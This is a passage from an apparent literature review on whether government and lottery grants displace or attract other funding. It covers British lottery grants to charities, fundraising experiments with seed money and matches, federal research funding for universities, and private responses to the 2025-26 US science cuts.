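| Medium, borderline within meetings | £0.48 | £1.11 | £0.21 to £2.01 |
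| Medium, borderline across meetings | £0.78 | £1.50 | £0.28 to £2.71 |

The displacement rate for small charities over five years is close to zero in all three samples. In the full sample, its confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 0.29, which excludes any rate close to the American figure.

Only the medium charities show evidence of crowding in, and it is weak. The full-sample estimate of £1.64 per £1 granted implies a displacement rate of −0.64, but it differs from £1 only at the 10 per cent significance level. Among borderline cases within meetings, the estimate falls to £1.11, and its interval is wide enough to include both £0.25 (a displacement rate of 0.75) and £2.

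The timing is also odd. Borderline medium charities had gained only 48 pence per pound after three years, significantly less than £1. The fifth year alone, after the grant had ended, added 57 pence, about half of the five-year total. The income data stop in 2008, so the fifth-year figure includes only charities whose applications were considered by 2004. The earlier draft stated without qualification that some smaller charities gained more than a pound per pound. The published version says that the data "lend some support" to crowding in for medium charities, and the data don't justify a stronger claim.

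### Why the American result differs

Andreoni and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what the grants paid for. In the American data, crowding out came mainly from managers cutting back on fundraising. A grant tied to a new advice service does not cover existing costs, so it gives a manager less reason to cut back. And if the charity would never have sought other funding for the new service, there was none for the grant to displace.

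The grants were also very large for the charities that benefited most. A typical small winner received £120,000, more than twice its yearly income of £54,000. At a displacement rate of 0.75, it would have had to lose about £30,000 a year over three years. Few charities that size could have survived such a loss or raised £120,000 from anyone else.

The length of follow-up also matters, at least for medium charities. Andreoni and Payne's American equations relate donations to grants in the same year. If the British study had ended after three years, its borderline medium charities would have shown a displacement rate of about 0.52, which is similar to Payne's first American estimate. But small charities show little displacement even after three years, so the longer follow-up cannot fully explain the difference between the British and American results.

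The studies also measure different things. Few British charities reported their income in enough detail to separate donations from the rest, so Andreoni and colleagues used total income, which includes fees, contracts and other grants. If a new project earns a charity £30,000 in fees while its donations fall by £30,000, its total income stays the same, so only the American method would record a loss. Total income also includes any later lottery grants, which could explain some of the late rise among medium charities. The British result is therefore compatible with a fall in donations. It shows that small charities had about as much extra money as the lottery gave them, which is what a funder would most like to know, but not where the rest of their income came from.

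### Experiments with early and large gifts

Seed funding could explain why the lottery grants reduced other income so little, and why some medium-sized charities may have gained. The lottery study did not test this directly, but several experiments have, by varying what potential donors hear about money a project already has.

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 well-off households in Florida on behalf of a new environmental research centre at a university. They asked for help buying a $3,000 computer and told each household that the centre already had 10, 33 or 67 per cent of the price. The response rate rose with the seed money, from 3.7 to 6.4 to 8.2 per cent, and the average gift more than doubled from the lowest seed level to the highest. For every 500 letters, donors gave $291 when the seed was $300, $834 when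 it was $1,000 and $1,630 when it was $2,000.

Each extra dollar of seed money attracted about 79 cents in gifts, a displacement rate of −0.79. This is strong crowding in, but List and Lucking-Reiley point out that a charity supplying its own seed money would not have recovered the cost. The 183 gifts were small, totalling $5,509, and there was no comparison group without seed money.

Two results cast doubt on the standard explanation that seed money reassures donors that a project will raise the minimum it needs. First, half of the letters promised a refund if the appeal fell short. Donors who received that promise risked nothing if others failed to give, so they didn't need the reassurance. Yet seed money raised their gifts about as much as everyone else's. Second, gifts rose steadily with the amount of seed money, whereas the theory predicts a jump from nothing to the full amount. List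 and Lucking-Reiley think it more likely that donors took the seed money as a sign that the centre was worth supporting, or as a hint about how much to give.

In *Matched Fundraising*, Huck and Rasul (2010) tested how a large donor should use their money. They sent letters to people who had recently bought tickets from a Munich opera house, asking them to support a music project for disadvantaged children. Some letters mentioned no other donor, some said an anonymous donor had given €60,000, and others said the donor would match gifts at 50 or 100 per cent, up to a total of €60,000. Each version went to about 3,750 people.

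| Letter | Response rate | Average gift, without the match |
|---|---|---|
| No other donor | 3.7% | €74 |
| €60,000 already given | 3.5% | €132 |
| Gifts matched at 50% | 4.2% | €101 |
| Gifts matched at 100% | 4.2% | €92 |

Response rates did not differ significantly, but news of the lead gift raised the average donation by more than three-quarters. Matching produced smaller donations than announcing the lead gift alone, apparently because people who knew the donor would double their gift gave less themselves. With the match included, the project still received more per gift, €185 at the higher rate, but a charity free to use a lead gift as it liked would have done better to announce it without offering a match.

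A lead gift crowds in more donations when more people hear of it. By these figures, announcing the gift raised about €1.84 more per letter. Announcing it to all 25,000 people in the opera's full mailing would have raised about €46,000 more, or 77 cents for each euro of the lead gift, while announcing it to 5,000 would have raised only 15 cents per euro. No single displacement rate therefore describes such a gift, and a cause with few potential donors has less to gain from a lead gift.

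The ranking of the two methods may not hold for poorer donors. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, a summary on Steffen Huck's website, describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan in which matching raised total giving by 37 per cent. It is therefore risky to apply the Munich result directly to other donors, including those offered matches by AI safety funders.

### Who treats a grant as a signal

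If donors treat large gifts as evidence of a charity's quality, it should matter who gave them. Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, tested this with TechnoServe, a charity that helps farmers and small businesses in poor countries. They wrote to 61,466 Americans who had never given to it and offered to add two dollars for every dollar donated. Half the letters named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the match, and the other half called the source anonymous.

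Naming the foundation raised the share of people who gave within three months from 0.84 to 1.06 per cent, and the money raised per letter from 31 to 44 cents, or roughly $4,000 more over about 30,000 letters. More people in the named group also gave in the following years, although the match had ended. The whole effect came from people who had previously supported poverty charities that the Gates Foundation also funds, and who probably were more likely to know its work. In a separate mailing to 51,971 past donors, letters offering a match from the foundation raised 28 cents each, compared with 16 cents for letters with no match.

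Karlan and List favour the explanation that donors trusted the foundation's research, but their own follow-up evidence is mixed. In a survey, telling people the foundation was a major donor raised the share who rated TechnoServe "very good" or "excellent" from 27 to about 35 per cent, while the average rating barely moved. Adding that the donor had investigated the charity first ought to have strengthened the effect, but the effect disappeared. On a charity-rating website, a list labelled as the foundation's picks raised about twice as much per visitor as an unlabelled one. But only about 80 of the million visitors gave, so a few large gifts could account for the difference, and some donors may simply have noticed a famous name.

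Signals should matter most for charities that donors know least about. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, tested this with the tax returns of about 29,000 American social-service charities from 1998 to 2003. He used each state's payments under Supplemental Security Income, a federal programme for poor people who are old or disabled, as an instrument for grants. The estimates suggest that an extra dollar of grants raised donations by 10 to 30 cents, though most fell just short of significance even at the 10 per cent level. The increase was larger for young charities and disappeared for the oldest.

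Heutel's estimate appears to conflict with Andreoni and Payne's, which came from the same kind of tax returns, largely because the two hold different things constant. Heutel controlled for fundraising, so the 10 to 30 cents should be compared with donors' direct reaction to a grant, which Andreoni and Payne put at close to zero. The lottery data loosely fit the age pattern. Charities under ten years old gained somewhat more from a grant, but size mattered more than age.

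Professional funders seem to behave differently from these donors. Andreoni and colleagues report that Andreoni and Payne's Canadian research contains some evidence that a charity's income from other foundations falls when it wins a government grant. The suggested reason is that foundations are better informed than individuals. A foundation that has already read a charity's accounts and met its staff learns little about its quality from a government grant, but learns that the charity now needs less money. The lottery's own committees do not seem to have favoured or avoided charities that had recently won money elsewhere, since winners' incomes had grown no faster or slower than losers' in the years before the decision.

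## Federal research grants and other money for universities

Payne (2009), in *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?*, a review of research on crowding out, argues that donors may treat federal research grants to universities as a signal of quality. American federal agencies ask other scientists to review proposals before funding them. Few donors could judge a proposal in immunology themselves, though they can form some opinion of a food bank by visiting it. If donors do treat research grants as a signal, federal money for science could attract gifts, even though Payne's earlier work found that grants to shelters and food banks displaced them.

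Universities also have many other funders who might react to changes in federal funding. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, report that federal agencies paid for 63 per cent of scientific research at American doctoral universities between 2010 and 2014. The universities themselves paid for 19 per cent, while companies, non-profits, and state and local governments each contributed 5 or 6 per cent. Most studies find that non-federal funding rises when federal funding does, but much of the increase may be the universities' own money, and the response from outside funders looks small.

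### Private donations

Payne tested the signalling idea in 2001 on private and public universities. The study compared each university with itself over time and used instrumental variables for federal research money. An extra federal dollar raised private donations to research universities by about 65 cents, a displacement rate of −0.65. Donations fell by 9 cents at universities whose highest degree is a master's and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges. *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2009) cites point estimates of 64 to 68 cents from Payne's study for the years after 1980, with no significant difference between private and public universities.

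The result depends on whether the instruments work. In related research with Aloysius Siow, Payne used the number of a university's alumni on the congressional committees that allocate federal spending as an instrument. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry, objects that this instrument has little statistical power and that politicians may have little influence over grants awarded on scientific merit. A study of donations that used it would have a further problem, because a university with well-connected alumni may also be good at attracting gifts.

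Donations to a university may also go to things other than research. If a federal grant makes a university more prominent and an alumnus responds by endowing a scholarship, the grant has increased donations without increasing private funding for research.

### Other money for the life sciences

Blume-Kohout and colleagues measured research spending instead of gifts. They followed 272 universities from 1998 to 2006, a period in which the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) doubled. Each year, the average university spent $46.8 million of federal money and $28.5 million from all other sources on the life sciences.

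Their instrument uses the NIH's division into separate institutes, each with its own subject and budget from Congress. Suppose that in 1997 a university received 60 per cent of its NIH money from the cancer institute and 40 per cent from the institute for infectious diseases. If Congress then raised the first budget by half and doubled the second, the university's predicted funding would rise by 70 per cent. The prediction uses only the university's 1997 funding shares and Congress's budget decisions, so it should not reflect later changes at the university, such as a new dean or a successful round of hiring. It also tracks actual federal funding very closely, with an F-statistic of 244, compared with 7 for the grant instruments in Andreoni and Payne's study of social-service charities.

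Using this instrument, Blume-Kohout and colleagues estimated that an extra federal dollar raised other life-science funding by 33 cents the following year. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of 18 to 48 cents, or a displacement rate between −0.48 and −0.18. A simple comparison across universities gave 47 cents, and comparing each university with itself over time gave 31 cents. Among other explanations, they tested whether Congress had favoured diseases that drug companies were already pursuing, and found no link between the institutes' budgets and the number of drugs entering clinical trials for the same diseases.

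A more serious doubt is that the estimates may reflect differences in university size. They are in dollars, and when research money is growing everywhere, a large university gains more dollars from every source than a small one. Suppose one university has $100 million of federal money and $60 million of other money, a second has a tenth as much of each, and all four amounts grow by 10 per cent for unrelated reasons. The large university gains $9 million more in federal money than the small one and $5.4 million more in other money. A comparison in dollars would then show 60 cents of crowding in for each additional federal dollar, even though federal money did not cause the growth in other money.

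Blume-Kohout and colleagues control for each university's research money in other fields, which should remove some of this bias, but two of their checks suggest that some remains. In the first, they used a simpler instrument that ignored specialisms and relied only on each university's share of the whole NIH budget. The estimate barely changed, at 36 cents, so differences in specialism seem to contribute little to the result. In the second, they repeated the analysis in percentages, which largely avoids the problem of size, and found no significant effect.

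They prefer the version in dollars because the percentage version cannot include zeros, so it dropped 93 universities that had no money from some sources in some years. A signal might matter most at these universities. This is a fair reason to include the smaller universities, but the 33 cents is still much less certain for the larger ones, which receive most of the money.

The effect also depends on the period. The published version of the study, *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment* (2014), puts the effect at 26 cents during the NIH's expansion from 1998 to 2003. From 2006, when federal money was harder to win, the more research-intensive universities used other funding to keep their research spending stable.

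### Topping up and matching rules

Blume-Kohout and colleagues calculated non-federal funding by subtracting federal money from the total, so their 33 cents includes any money the university spent itself. A university that wins a large grant may have to equip a laboratory or pay a new professor's start-up costs. Some federal grants also require the recipient to contribute. In either case, non-federal spending rises without any outside funder giving more.

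These contributions are large enough to account for the whole effect. In Lanahan and colleagues' figures, universities spent about 30 cents of their own on research for every federal dollar. Brown and Guile (2026), in *How the American Research University Survives*, report that the figure rose from 38 to 46 cents in the decade or so to 2023. These are averages, so they don't show what a university does with one more federal dollar. But if universities kept to their usual ratio, they would add 30 cents or more for an extra federal dollar, even if no one else responded.

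The university's contribution still counts toward the research a grant produces, but it is less valuable than new outside money because the university has to take it from something else. Brown and Guile say that the growth in universities' own research spending contributed to higher tuition fees. A university might also take the money from a department with no federal grants, so the funded field would grow at the expense of another.

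Official statistics do not cleanly separate donations from universities' own money. Lanahan and colleagues note that a university's "own" funds include income from endowments and gifts that it later allocates to research. A donor impressed by a federal grant might therefore give to the university's general fund, and the research accounts would record the gift as the university's money. Lanahan and colleagues interviewed university offices and found that practices varied so much that they left universities' own funds out of their analysis.

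### Companies, non-profits and states counted separately

When the universities' own money is excluded, Lanahan and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring how outside funders respond. It covers 3,460 scientific fields at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014, where a field is roughly a department, such as chemistry at one university. They examined changes within each field, controlled for its other funders and the previous year's funding, and used amounts from earlier years as instruments.

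The results are elasticities. Each of the three outside funders provided about 9 cents for every federal dollar, so multiplying an elasticity by 0.09 gives roughly how many dollars that funder's support changes with each additional federal dollar.

| Funder | Rise for each 1 per cent rise in federal money (95 per cent interval) | Approximate extra money per federal dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.47 per cent (0.32 to 0.62) | 4 cents |
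| Non-profits | 0.41 per cent (0.27 to 0.55) | 4 cents |
| State and local governments | 0.22 per cent (0.07 to 0.37) | 2 cents |

The total is about 10 cents, a displacement rate of −0.10. In Lanahan and colleagues' own example for the life sciences at public universities, a $224,000 rise in a field's federal money goes with $8,900 more from companies and $12,800 more from non-profits, which is nearly the same rate. Blume-Kohout's estimate is higher, at 33 cents, as one would expect if most of that came from the universities, though the studies also differ in years, fields and methods.

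Even the 10 cents may not be a response to federal money. A department that hires a leading scientist will probably win more money from every funder, and earlier funding is a doubtful instrument because the scientist's reputation may have affected it too. A study with more instruments than it needs can test whether they agree with one another, and here they failed the test for all three funders. Lanahan and colleagues reply that the test is unreliable with as many as 61 instruments. They explicitly do not claim to have shown cause and effect, although their conclusion describes federal money as "inducing" other investment.

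Zeros are a problem in this study too. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the observations for each outside funder are zero, and zero has no logarithm, so Lanahan and colleagues replaced each one with $1. In logarithms, a department's first $1,000 from a company then counts as a change ten times as large as an increase from $100,000 to $200,000. Blume-Kohout and colleagues had rejected this method because their results depended heavily on the number they substituted for zero. The elasticities may therefore reflect small first grants more than changes in large ones, which makes the conversion into cents uncertain.

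Lanahan and colleagues found a plausible pattern across fields, using three methods and emphasising only results that held up in all of them. In the life sciences, more federal funding was associated with more funding from companies and non-profits. In engineering, it was associated with more from companies and state governments, and in the social sciences with more from non-profits and states. Mathematics and computer science showed no consistent effect overall. Among the best-funded quarter of departments in those subjects, the elasticities were 1.21 for companies and 1.06 for non-profits, but these figures come from only 476 observations, and the confidence interval for non-profits runs from about 0.01 to 2.11.

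### Signals from lesser-known universities

If grants work as signals, they should matter most at lesser-known universities, just as Heutel found they attracted more donations to younger charities. Blume-Kohout and colleagues tested this by comparing different kinds of university.

| Universities | Extra non-federal money per federal dollar | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No doctorates in science or engineering | $1.05 | $0.87 to $1.23 |
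| Award such doctorates | $0.32 | $0.16 to $0.48 |
| Lowest third by earlier federal funding | $0.91 | −$0.05 to $1.87 |
| Middle third | $0.54 | $0.22 to $0.86 |
| Highest third | $0.21 | −$0.07 to $0.49 |
| Outside the top 50 in a national ranking | $0.46 | $0.22 to $0.70 |
| In the top 50 | $0.19 | −$0.02 to $0.40 |

All the differences are in the direction we would expect from signalling, but only the one between universities with and without doctoral programs is clearly larger than chance would produce. The 2014 version of the study reports that the effect persisted at less research-intensive universities after the NIH's expansion ended.

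Topping up could produce the same pattern. A college with few laboratories may have to spend heavily on its first large federal project, while a major research university already has the equipment and staff. Blume-Kohout and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate signalling from the possibility that federal money makes other research money more productive. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a foundation's new grant from the college's own spending.

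Payne found the opposite pattern, with more donations at research universities and fewer at colleges that do little research. Both studies could be right. A liberal arts college that wins a federal grant might spend more of its own money on research, while its donors, who mostly want to support teaching, decide it needs their donations less. If so, the extra research money at small colleges would not be evidence that outside funders saw the grant as a signal.

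Lanahan and colleagues' results do not fit the signalling account well either. In the best-funded quarter of departments, the elasticity was 0.52 for non-profits and 0.66 for companies, compared with 0.37 and 0.35 in the rest. These differences could be due to chance. The sample also leaves out newcomers winning their first grant, because it includes only departments that had federal money in all five years.

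Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023) provide a more direct test by following individual donors. In *Research Grants Crowding Out and Crowding In Donations to Higher Education*, they used a record of every private gift to one large public university from 1938 to 2012, and information on all its alumni, to track gifts over short periods as the university's research funding changed. When the university received more from the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of research outside medicine, more people gave but the average gift was smaller.

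The effect on total donations depends on which change is larger. If the number of gifts rises by 10 per cent and the average falls by 10 per cent, the university receives 1 per cent less. The average can fall without anyone giving less, because new donors who give small amounts also lower it. Gannaway and colleagues found that new donors responded differently from previous donors, and state residents differently from people outside the state.

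The larger number of donors fits the idea that National Science Foundation grants act as a signal to donors, but Gannaway and colleagues found no such effects from other federal research money. The NIH also reviews proposals carefully, so if donors were responding to scientific review in general, its grants should have attracted them too. Perhaps the university publicised its National Science Foundation grants more, or donors recognised the foundation's name. The study covers only one university, so it is hard to know whether the difference would appear elsewhere.

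### State governments

State governments have a stronger reason than most donors to cut back when federal money arrives, because they can spend the savings on something else or return them to taxpayers. Using data from 1979 to 2006, Wu (2009) found that a dollar from a National Science Foundation programme for states that win few research grants reduced state support for academic research by 50 cents. Wu and Merriman (2017) used data from 1985 to 2012 and found that a dollar of federal research money reduced state funding for public universities by 15 cents, and by more when federal funding was growing slowly.

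Across the 50 states from 2006 to 2021, federal research money had no significant influence on what states spent on academic research, with or without instrumental variables. But in 2021 about 17 per cent of the state spending in these figures was federal money that the states had passed on. When that money rises, state spending appears to rise with it, which could hide a cut in what the states contribute from their own taxes.

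State agencies, such as departments of transport or agriculture, responded differently. A 1 per cent rise in federal research grants to these agencies raised the states' own spending on agency research by 0.35 per cent, or by 0.39 per cent when estimated with instrumental variables, though the latter estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The researchers describe the effect as 35 cents per federal dollar, but their figures are elasticities, which relate percentage changes rather than dollar amounts. If an agency received twice as much from the federal government as from its state, an elasticity of 0.35 would mean about 18 cents of extra state spending per federal dollar.

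The proposed explanation is that states pay for research whose benefits stay within the state, such as better ways to maintain roads, rather than projects that help people everywhere, such as cancer research. The titles of federal grants support this description of the work, since grants to universities are mostly for medicine, while those to state agencies concern subjects such as transport, regulation and the environment.

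Matching rules could explain the result just as well. One federal programme for transport planning typically requires states to pay 20 per cent of the cost, or 25 cents for each federal dollar. Another, for research reserves in estuaries, limits the federal share to 70 per cent, so the state must contribute at least 43 cents per federal dollar. A state following such rules would increase its spending by about the estimated amount even if it had no more interest in research than before. The instruments are also questionable. One is the number of administrators a state employs, but a state with more administrators may also choose to run more research of its own.

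Studies of other federal grants are another reason to be cautious about apparent crowding in. Payne's review describes Knight's work on highways, in which states appeared, on a simple analysis, to spend more when federal money rose. After Knight allowed for the politics that determine which states receive the money, each federal dollar displaced between 88 cents and $1.12 of state spending. In Gordon's study of federal money for schools, local funding did not change in the first year but fell by nearly a dollar for each federal dollar over the next two years. Governments set budgets in advance, so a study that covers only the year a grant arrives can miss most of their response.

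## When federal research money is cut

In 2004, the American government cut university computer science funding at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from $214 million to $123 million. One reason it gave was that companies were paying for more university research. That argument works only if company funding can replace federal funding. Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied individual researchers after sudden federal cuts in their fields. Private funders replaced some of the lost money, but the researchers then published less basic science, patented more and founded fewer companies.

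### Sudden cuts in narrow fields

Babina and colleagues used records of every research grant at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017 and of everyone those grants paid. They linked these people to patents, biomedical publications, and confidential tax and census records of their later jobs.

Each federal programme in the data covers a narrow subject, such as cardiovascular disease. Babina and colleagues looked for programmes whose funding fell by at least 40 per cent in one year, had not changed sharply in the two years before, and later recovered. They found 61 and compared about 1,300 researchers who had depended on these programmes with 16,700 in programmes that never had such a cut. The typical programme lost about half its funding and recovered within three years, but the researchers' own federal funding was still down several years later.

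The cuts seem to have had little to do with the quality of the science. Agencies often cut one programme to spend more on another. Companies working in the affected subjects did not patent less, and new firms did not become rarer, which suggests that the subjects had not run out of promising ideas. The effects were generally larger among researchers whose grants were at least two years old, who would soon have needed new ones.

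The table shows the changes relative to unaffected researchers, with 95 per cent confidence intervals implied by the standard errors.

| Outcome | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal money | −28% (−36% to −19%) |
| All research money | −14% (−26% to −1%) |
| Private money | +15% (−15% to +55%) |
| Private money, in fields where it is common | +29% (−5% to +75%) |
| Publications | −15% (−27% to −4%) |
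| Basic-science publications | −26% (−43% to −8%) |
| Publications that later patents cite | +29% (+10% to +47%) |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | About double (+28% to +198%) |
| New high-tech companies | About −80% (−13% to a total loss) |

The results for patents and start-ups depend on very few events. A researcher had about a 0.23 per cent chance of each in a given year, so 1,300 researchers would normally produce about three patents and three start-ups a year. The fall in total publications loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for similarities between researchers in the same department or programme, but the falls in basic and highly cited publications remain significant.

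### How much of the money private funders replaced

Babina and colleagues do not report how many dollars private funders added for each federal dollar lost, and their percentages allow only a rough estimate. On average, 80 per cent of a researcher's money was federal and 13 per cent private. A researcher with $100,000 would have lost about $22,400 of their $80,000 in federal money. If their total fell by 14 per cent, or $14,000, other funders must have replaced $8,400, which is 38 per cent of the federal loss. But a 15 per cent rise in their $13,000 of private money would add only about $2,000, or 9 per cent of the loss.

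The two answers differ partly because the estimates are imprecise and come from equations with different controls. Only 22 per cent of the yearly records show any private money, and an average percentage change means little when most people start from zero. Private funders plausibly replaced between a tenth and two-fifths of the lost money, but the data cannot rule out that they replaced none.

That is a displacement rate of about 0.1 to 0.4. Most studies of universities, however, find that other funding rises along with federal funding, perhaps because universities top up their grants. Both findings could be true, since a researcher who loses a grant has a strong reason to look for another funder. In Babina and colleagues' data, money from universities, states and foreign governments fell slightly after the cuts, though not significantly.

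### Why the research changed

Companies often pay for university research to own the results. Babina and colleagues reviewed contracts between universities and companies, including one in which New York University's medical school gave the sponsor ownership of the results and agreed to keep them confidential. Federal grants typically leave researchers free to publish their work or build a company on it. Sergey Brin and Larry Page developed Google's search algorithm as students on a federal grant, and they could start a company based on it partly because the government claimed no rights to it.

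The patent data fit this explanation. After a cut, the number of patents owned by companies more than doubled. Over 40 per cent of company-owned patents in the data belonged to a firm that had funded the research, compared with 1.6 per cent expected by chance. The additional patents also tended to attract fewer citations and to influence a narrower range of later inventions.

Other explanations fit the results less well on their own. A shortage of money should have reduced patents along with publications. A shift from basic to applied work could explain the extra patents, but not the loss of start-ups, which also need an applied idea. All three factors may have contributed.

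The study counts grants from both non-profits and companies as "private" money and does not separate their effects. A foundation that lets researchers publish freely and claims no patents might preserve more of the original work than a company would.

Private funders can therefore replace lost federal money without replacing the research it paid for. If private money had bought the same research, basic publications should have fallen roughly in line with total funding, by about 14 per cent. They fell by 26 per cent, almost as much as federal funding. Private funders may have replaced over a third of the money but almost none of the basic science, although the confidence interval is too wide to be sure. Researchers produced more patents with less money, so a funder who cared only about patents would reach the opposite conclusion.

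### The federal cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration proposed much larger cuts than Congress accepted. For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September 2026, it asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 57 per cent, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. It also proposed cutting the NIH by nearly 40 per cent. The Science Philanthropy Alliance, an association of research funders, estimated that the whole request would have reduced federal funding for basic and applied research by 37 per cent.

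Congress cut the NSF's budget by 3.4 per cent, to $8.75 billion. It gave the NIH $47.2 billion, which the university association AAU puts at 0.9 per cent more than the year before. Zhang (2026) reports in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* that the Energy Department's science office also received a slight increase.

The agencies then spent this money differently. The NIH used its whole grant budget in both years, but *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges, shows that the number of grants fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. One reason is that the NIH paid for more projects in full at the start instead of year by year. It spent about $2.1 billion on new projects this way in 2025, up from $964 million in 2024. Some of that money will pay for research in later years,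 so the fall in the number of grants overstates the loss of research.

At the NSF, the shortfall was in dollars too. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 the agency had awarded 6,200 grants worth $6.3 billion, compared with 8,600 worth $8.1 billion a year earlier. The New York Times later reported that the NSF had withheld $1.4 billion in research money, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). The agency does not have to return this money to the Treasury, so it could still spend it. Wen's (2026) Chinese summary of a *Nature* story describes a central account holding about $1 billion, mostly for a programme in areas such as advanced materials and artificial intelligence.

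Some fields lost far more than the totals show. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a newsletter essay on the NSF's budget, calculates that the NSF's main research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, but the agency's six traditional research divisions lost $860 million, or 16 per cent. Social science lost 40 per cent and biology 27 per cent.

A displacement rate is hard to calculate because the proposed cut differed so much from the outcome. Suppose donors gave $100 million in response to the NSF's troubles. That would be 2 per cent of the $5.16 billion cut the White House proposed, 7 per cent of the $1.4 billion withheld, and 32 per cent of the $310 million cut Congress passed. Donors who acted in 2025 did not yet know which of these amounts they were replacing.

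### What foundations, donors and companies did

The largest responses described in Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) came from the Simons and Moore foundations. Simons committed $45 million to hire 55 junior professors in New York state and added $33.7 million to two other programmes. Moore set aside $55 million for about 400 postdoctoral researchers. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, which distributes about $11 million a year, gave $800,000 to 11 scientists whose funding had stopped or stalled.

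The American Society of Hematology pledged more than $12 million to support scientists (Fierce Biotech, *American Society of Hematology launches $12M effort to support scientists*). In San Diego, the Prebys Foundation started a $7 million emergency fund for biomedical research (Times of San Diego, *Prebys Foundation launches $7M emergency fund to safeguard biomedical research*, 2025). The W. M. Keck Foundation supported 75 pairs of professors and doctoral students in California for two years, which raised its yearly spending on basic research grants by more than half (*WMKF Bridge Funding Initiative*).

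Excluding Keck, which gives no separate amount for the initiative, these commitments total about $154 million, or 11 per cent of what the NSF alone withheld. Many other funders responded, so the full total is higher. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Navigating a New Era for Discovery* says the group influenced more than $515 million in new science funding in 2025, but some of that money would presumably have been given even without the cuts.

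Some of the $154 million may not be additional either. The Moore Foundation's $55 million was part of more than $210 million it spent on science in 2025. If the foundation would otherwise have given the $55 million to other scientists, it helped the postdocs but did not increase total research funding.

Ordinary donors do not seem to have responded strongly. Gifts to American colleges rose by about 4 per cent to $78.8 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, which only kept up with inflation, according to Insight Into Academia's *New CASE Report*. That figure covers gifts for every purpose and is too early to include much reaction to the cuts.

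There is even less evidence about companies. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported in August that many scientists were approaching companies and foundations for money, while others were shrinking their teams. The newest national figures on who pays for university research cover 2024, so they cannot show whether companies have increased their support.

The Simons Foundation received far more applications in late 2025. The Universities Research Association's *The Role of Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026) describes a forum where speakers reported growing competition for grants. This greater demand does not mean that scientists received more foundation money.

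Participants at the forum also explained why federal cuts could make some philanthropy less effective. Foundations often pay to test an idea that the government can later fund on a larger scale. At Arizona State University, for example, early gifts paid for tests of a compact X-ray laser, which then attracted significant federal money. If the government is less likely to provide that later funding, seed funding loses much of its value, and a foundation might reasonably do less of it.

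### The size of science philanthropy

In 2023, the federal government provided $58.6 billion for research at American universities and non-profit institutions, and philanthropy provided $24.2 billion. The philanthropic total included $16.8 billion from non-profit funders and $7.4 billion in income from endowments created by past gifts, according to Hujber's summary of the Science Philanthropy Alliance's figures. The Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) gives $63.3 billion of federal money and $27.0 billion of philanthropy for 2024.

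*Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership* (Conn, Cowhey and colleagues, 2023) estimates that philanthropy provided $21.5 billion in 2021, about 42 per cent of the federal amount. The Alliance's figure for 2023 is $24.2 billion, or 41 per cent of the federal amount. Since the ratios are similar, the difference between the two figures may mostly reflect two years of growth.

Differences in method can matter more, because only part of what universities themselves spend on research comes from past gifts. Kate Lowry of the Science Philanthropy Alliance told Brandwein in an interview that an earlier count had estimated philanthropy by adding universities' own funds to non-profit support. Using that method, the Alliance estimated $25 billion for basic research alone in 2021, more than Conn and colleagues' figure for all research. The newer method counts endowment income separately.

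Estimates of philanthropic funding also depend on how much of research non-profits' own money is counted. *U.S. Nonprofits Spent $31 Billion on R&D Activities in FY 2023*, from the federal science statistics office NCSES, reports that these organisations used $8.4 billion of their own funds for R&D, compared with $2.7 billion from foundations and other non-profits and $1.5 billion from individual donors. Their own funds may include fees and other earnings as well as gifts.

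Most philanthropic money already pays for existing work, so replacing lost federal money depends mainly on how much more donors can give. If the proposed 37 per cent cut had fallen evenly on the $58.6 billion, it would have removed about $21.7 billion a year. Non-profit funders would have had to more than double their $16.8 billion to replace it. To replace the $1.4 billion that the NSF withheld, they would need to give only about 8 per cent more, which is at least conceivable.

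### Rescuing one field or all of them

Suppose a foundation has $40 million to spare. If one field loses $40 million, the foundation can replace all of it, which is a displacement rate of 1. If 61 fields each lose $40 million at the same time, it can replace less than 2 per cent of the total loss. The foundation is equally generous in both cases, but the rate is much lower in the second because its budget is limited.

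This makes it risky to apply Babina and colleagues' results to a general cut. The researchers affected by the cuts they studied were a small minority, and could approach funders whose usual applicants still had federal money. A general cut would send everyone to the same funders, as happened to the service charities that lost grants in 2025. The study also counts private money that only moved between researchers. If a company switches a grant from an unaffected field to an affected one, private funding appears to have replaced federal money, although the company has spent nothing extra.

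A large cut could instead attract donations that a small one would not. Few donors notice when one federal programme shrinks, whereas the events of 2025 led several foundations to create emergency funds. But most of those funds offer only temporary help. The physicist Mark Raizen told Physics Today that foundations stop funding an idea once someone has proved it, because it is no longer high-risk. Foundations may therefore be better at supporting researchers through a short gap than at permanently replacing a federal programme. On balance, a replacement rate of 0.1 to 0.4 is probably too high for a broad and lasting cut.

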